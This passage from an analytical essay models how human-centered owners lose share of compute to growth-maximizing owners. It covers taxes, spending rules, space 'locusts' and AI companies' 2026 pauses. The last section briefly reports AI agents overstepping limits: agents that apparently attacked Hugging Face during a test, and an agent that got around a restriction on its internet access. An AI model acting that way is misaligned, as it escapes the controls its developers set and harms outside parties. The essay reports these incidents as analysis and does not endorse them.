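| Everything 21 units produce | 14.7 | 14.7 | 62% |
| Nothing until year ten | 0 | 0 | 70% |

With the fund of 21 units, the human-centered share falls from 70 to 62 percent, which is Christiano's one-time loss. It then stays there because the remaining 49 units grow as fast as the maximizer's 30. The economy grows about 870-fold in ten years, but the fund still provides the same amount as at the start. It would suit owners who want everyone to have food, shelter and medical care at a fixed standard. If owners think people should share in the growth, they have to increase spending as output rises, and the loss compounds.

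Delaying all spending on people is the most complete form of imitation. Owners who do this for ten years end up with eight times as much compute as owners who spend 30 percent on people throughout, but anyone who needs a hospital during those years has to go without.

### When the loss stops

The loss compounds only while there is something left to grow into. Once all the useful land, energy and materials have owners, nobody can gain share by reinvesting more, and human-centered owners can spend freely. Their final share therefore depends on how much total compute grows before then:

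| Growth in total compute before it stops | Final human-centered share |
|---|---|
| 10-fold | 50% |
| 1,000-fold | 18% |
| 1,000,000-fold | 2.5% |

These figures depend on how much room there is to grow, and almost all of the Sun's energy is still unclaimed. The speed of growth doesn't affect them. If everyone grew twice as fast, the human-centered owners would reach the same 18 percent in half the time.

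The loss also stops if both sides come to reinvest the same fraction of their compute. Economists dispute whether this would happen. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay written with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the economist Philip Trammell argues that the rich could not pull away indefinitely in the past by saving more than others, because machines needed workers. As the rich accumulated more machines, each new one earned less and wages rose. Once AI and robots can do all the work, he argues, a shortage of workers will no longer reduce what each new machine earns, so people who persistently save more will get an ever larger share of all income.

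In a June 2026 interview with Trammell and Alex Imas, the director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, Patel asked why owners who value accumulation for its own sake would not end up with most of the wealth. Imas replied that people normally get less out of each additional purchase, and that rich people have often accumulated wealth to be admired, then spent it on things like libraries. They would also have less reason to keep investing if the returns on capital fell.

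Trammell replied that people who don't tire of capital already exist, but they haven't taken over the economy because their heirs squandered the money or their foundations spent it. Patel added that before index funds existed, a family had no easy way to make its fortune keep pace with the economy. He also argued that a few such owners would be enough, since their part of the economy grows faster than the rest.

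Imas is probably right about most people, but the model requires only one maximizer. Owners can also be firms and states, which don't die and leave their chips to careless heirs. But their leaders change, and a new leader may want to spend. Trammell expects owners to try harder to prevent this, through trusts that restrict spending and perhaps through AI systems that can commit to a policy more reliably than people.

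Human-centered owners could use the same devices to make themselves save. Christiano has argued that competition favors patience, not selfishness, because someone who wants to fill the future with happy people has as much reason to acquire resources now as someone who wants to fill it with copies of himself. So a high reinvestment rate doesn't prove that an owner is a growth maximizer. The owners whose losses compound are those who care about people alive today and won't make them wait.

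### Making the saver pay

Christiano's suggestion of taxing savers works well in the model. At the start, the human-centered owners spend 14.7 of the 70 units that the world produces in a year. A 21 percent tax on everyone's output would raise the same amount. If the tax replaced the human-centered owners' own welfare spending, both sides would reinvest 79 percent and grow at 0.55 a year, and the human-centered share would stay at 70 percent. The human-centered owners' compute would also grow faster than before, because part of the welfare spending would come from the maximizer's output.

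Trammell thinks collecting the tax would be the hard part. Owners can move capital abroad by building everything new in another country. If investors start with equal holdings in two countries and earn 5 percent a year, the country with lower taxes will have twice as much of their capital as the other after around a decade. At the growth rate in the model, this would take about seven months. Automation also removes a reason to stay, since a robot factory doesn't need a skilled local workforce. A country whose tax slows its growth may end up smaller and weaker than countries without the tax, so Trammell thinks an effective tax would need strong international coordination.

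He also considers a minimum spending rule, like the American law that generally requires charitable foundations to spend 5 percent of their assets each year. That rule would reduce the maximizer's growth rate only from 0.7 to 0.65. A rule that made it spend 30 percent of its output would equalize the growth rates. But regulators would have to decide what counts as spending, and a maximizer would prefer to spend on lobbying.

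### Strategies that good owners won't copy

Human-centered owners willing to reinvest everything and wait might still lose if the fastest way to grow destroys the resources they were waiting to use. In his July 2025 talk, Carlsmith gives the example of a race to colonize space against "locust-like" owners, who might burn all of a new galaxy to reach the next one 1 percent faster. An owner who wanted to use the galaxy for anything else would have to give up that use to copy this strategy.

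Carlsmith distinguishes competition with locusts from an arms race, in which both sides would be better off if they agreed to spend less on weapons. Even an AI that wanted to turn the universe into paper clips would agree not to waste galaxies, because it needs them for paper clips. The locusts have no reason to agree, because they want to consume resources as fast as possible.

There is a good argument that the locusts' advantage would be small. A civilization that plans to build happy societies could send out the same probes as the locusts, with a few extra instructions on what to do after the expansion ends. If the instructions slowed a probe by one part in a trillion, it would be a hundredth of a light-year behind after ten billion light-years. The civilization could also use up some resources early on, when a little extra speed might win many more galaxies. Because the universe is expanding,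 most distant galaxies are permanently out of reach, so a tiny difference in speed can accumulate for only a limited time. The loss in the reinvestment model stops when resources run out for the same reason. The argument assumes that the civilization is willing to wait billions of years.

Another reply is that defense may take fewer resources than attack. Objects in space are so far apart that whoever reaches a star first might protect it with a small part of its resources, unless an attacker sent far more. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance of this at perhaps 80 percent, and so expected that taking no precautions against locusts would lose about 20 percent of the future's value. The commenter conceded that the most efficient structures in space might be easy targets, and that some weapons might destroy whole regions without gaining the attacker anything. Carlsmith is wary of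 confident predictions about how wars in space would go.

If defense takes far fewer resources than attack, human-centered owners could keep what they already have, but a maximizer could still claim everything else first. Easier defense matters most to an owner who has fallen behind. After ten years in the reinvestment model, the maximizer has three and a half times as much compute as the human-centered owners. If it spends 10 percent of its output on weapons, they would have to spend 35 percent of theirs to match it. If defense takes a tenth of the resources that attack does, they need to spend only 3.5 percent.

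Carlsmith's other examples are closer to ordinary business and politics. An owner with moral rules may refuse to lie, cheat or steal when a rival does all three. The most competitive strategy might involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny, and an owner who objected to those would defeat its own purpose by using it. A rival might also save money by not caring whether its successors share its values, or by never checking whether it is making a moral mistake. In a comment on Christiano's post, Dai suggested that a rival could deliberately include suffering in its strategy so that nobody decent could copy it. Christiano wasn't sure that was possible.

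How much such scruples slow growth is an empirical question. Liberal democracies have competed well for about a century, which suggests that respect for people need not be a handicap, but Carlsmith considers that record a small sample of the possible political systems. He also concedes that he chose the locusts as the worst possible rival, and real competitors may have scruples or wasteful habits of their own. In the model, the outcome depends on the difference between the two sides. If the maximizer lost 30 percent of its output to internal theft, it would grow no faster than the human-centered owners.

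Carlsmith thinks the best futures would need some constraint on competition, at least to stop owners like the locusts from becoming powerful. He finds this frightening too, because an authority strong enough to impose it could become a tyranny or stop all further discovery.

### The pauses of 2026

AI companies held back some of their own work in 2026, which gives some idea of what a company gives up by doing so. In July, OpenAI found that its agents had probably attacked the company Hugging Face during a test. It paused some reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks and did not start its largest planned run until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' cyber abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September,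 after another agent got around a restriction on its internet access, OpenAI said it would pause training and much other work with its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

A short pause only slightly reduces an owner's share of the world's compute. At the recent growth rate of 3.3-fold a year, an owner with 20 percent that acquired nothing for two weeks would fall to 19.3 percent. Doing so every year for ten years would reduce its share to about 14 percent. The companies that paused in August probably lost less than this, because pausing a training run doesn't require cancelling chip orders. The pauses also didn't keep OpenAI out of the market for long, since it began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3. A company that shelved a finished model could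 lose much more compute, if its customers left for a rival's model.

Anthropic's policy shows that one company expected a longer pause could put it behind its competitors. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but in February 2026 it dropped that pledge and would no longer pause without a significant lead, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A company that is months ahead can stop for a few weeks and keep its lead, while one that is level with its rivals falls behind with any pause.

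These decisions are very weak evidence of the companies' values. OpenAI paused because its agents had gone beyond what it allowed them to do. A growth maximizer would also want to fix that, since a disobedient AI may waste its owner's resources or bring on lawsuits and new laws. Anthropic's change is just as ambiguous. A growth maximizer would drop a pledge that slowed it down, but a human-centered company might do the same if it feared that a less careful competitor would take its place. Better evidence would be a company that kept turning down safe, legal and profitable work because it harmed someone else, even as its rivals profited from that work.
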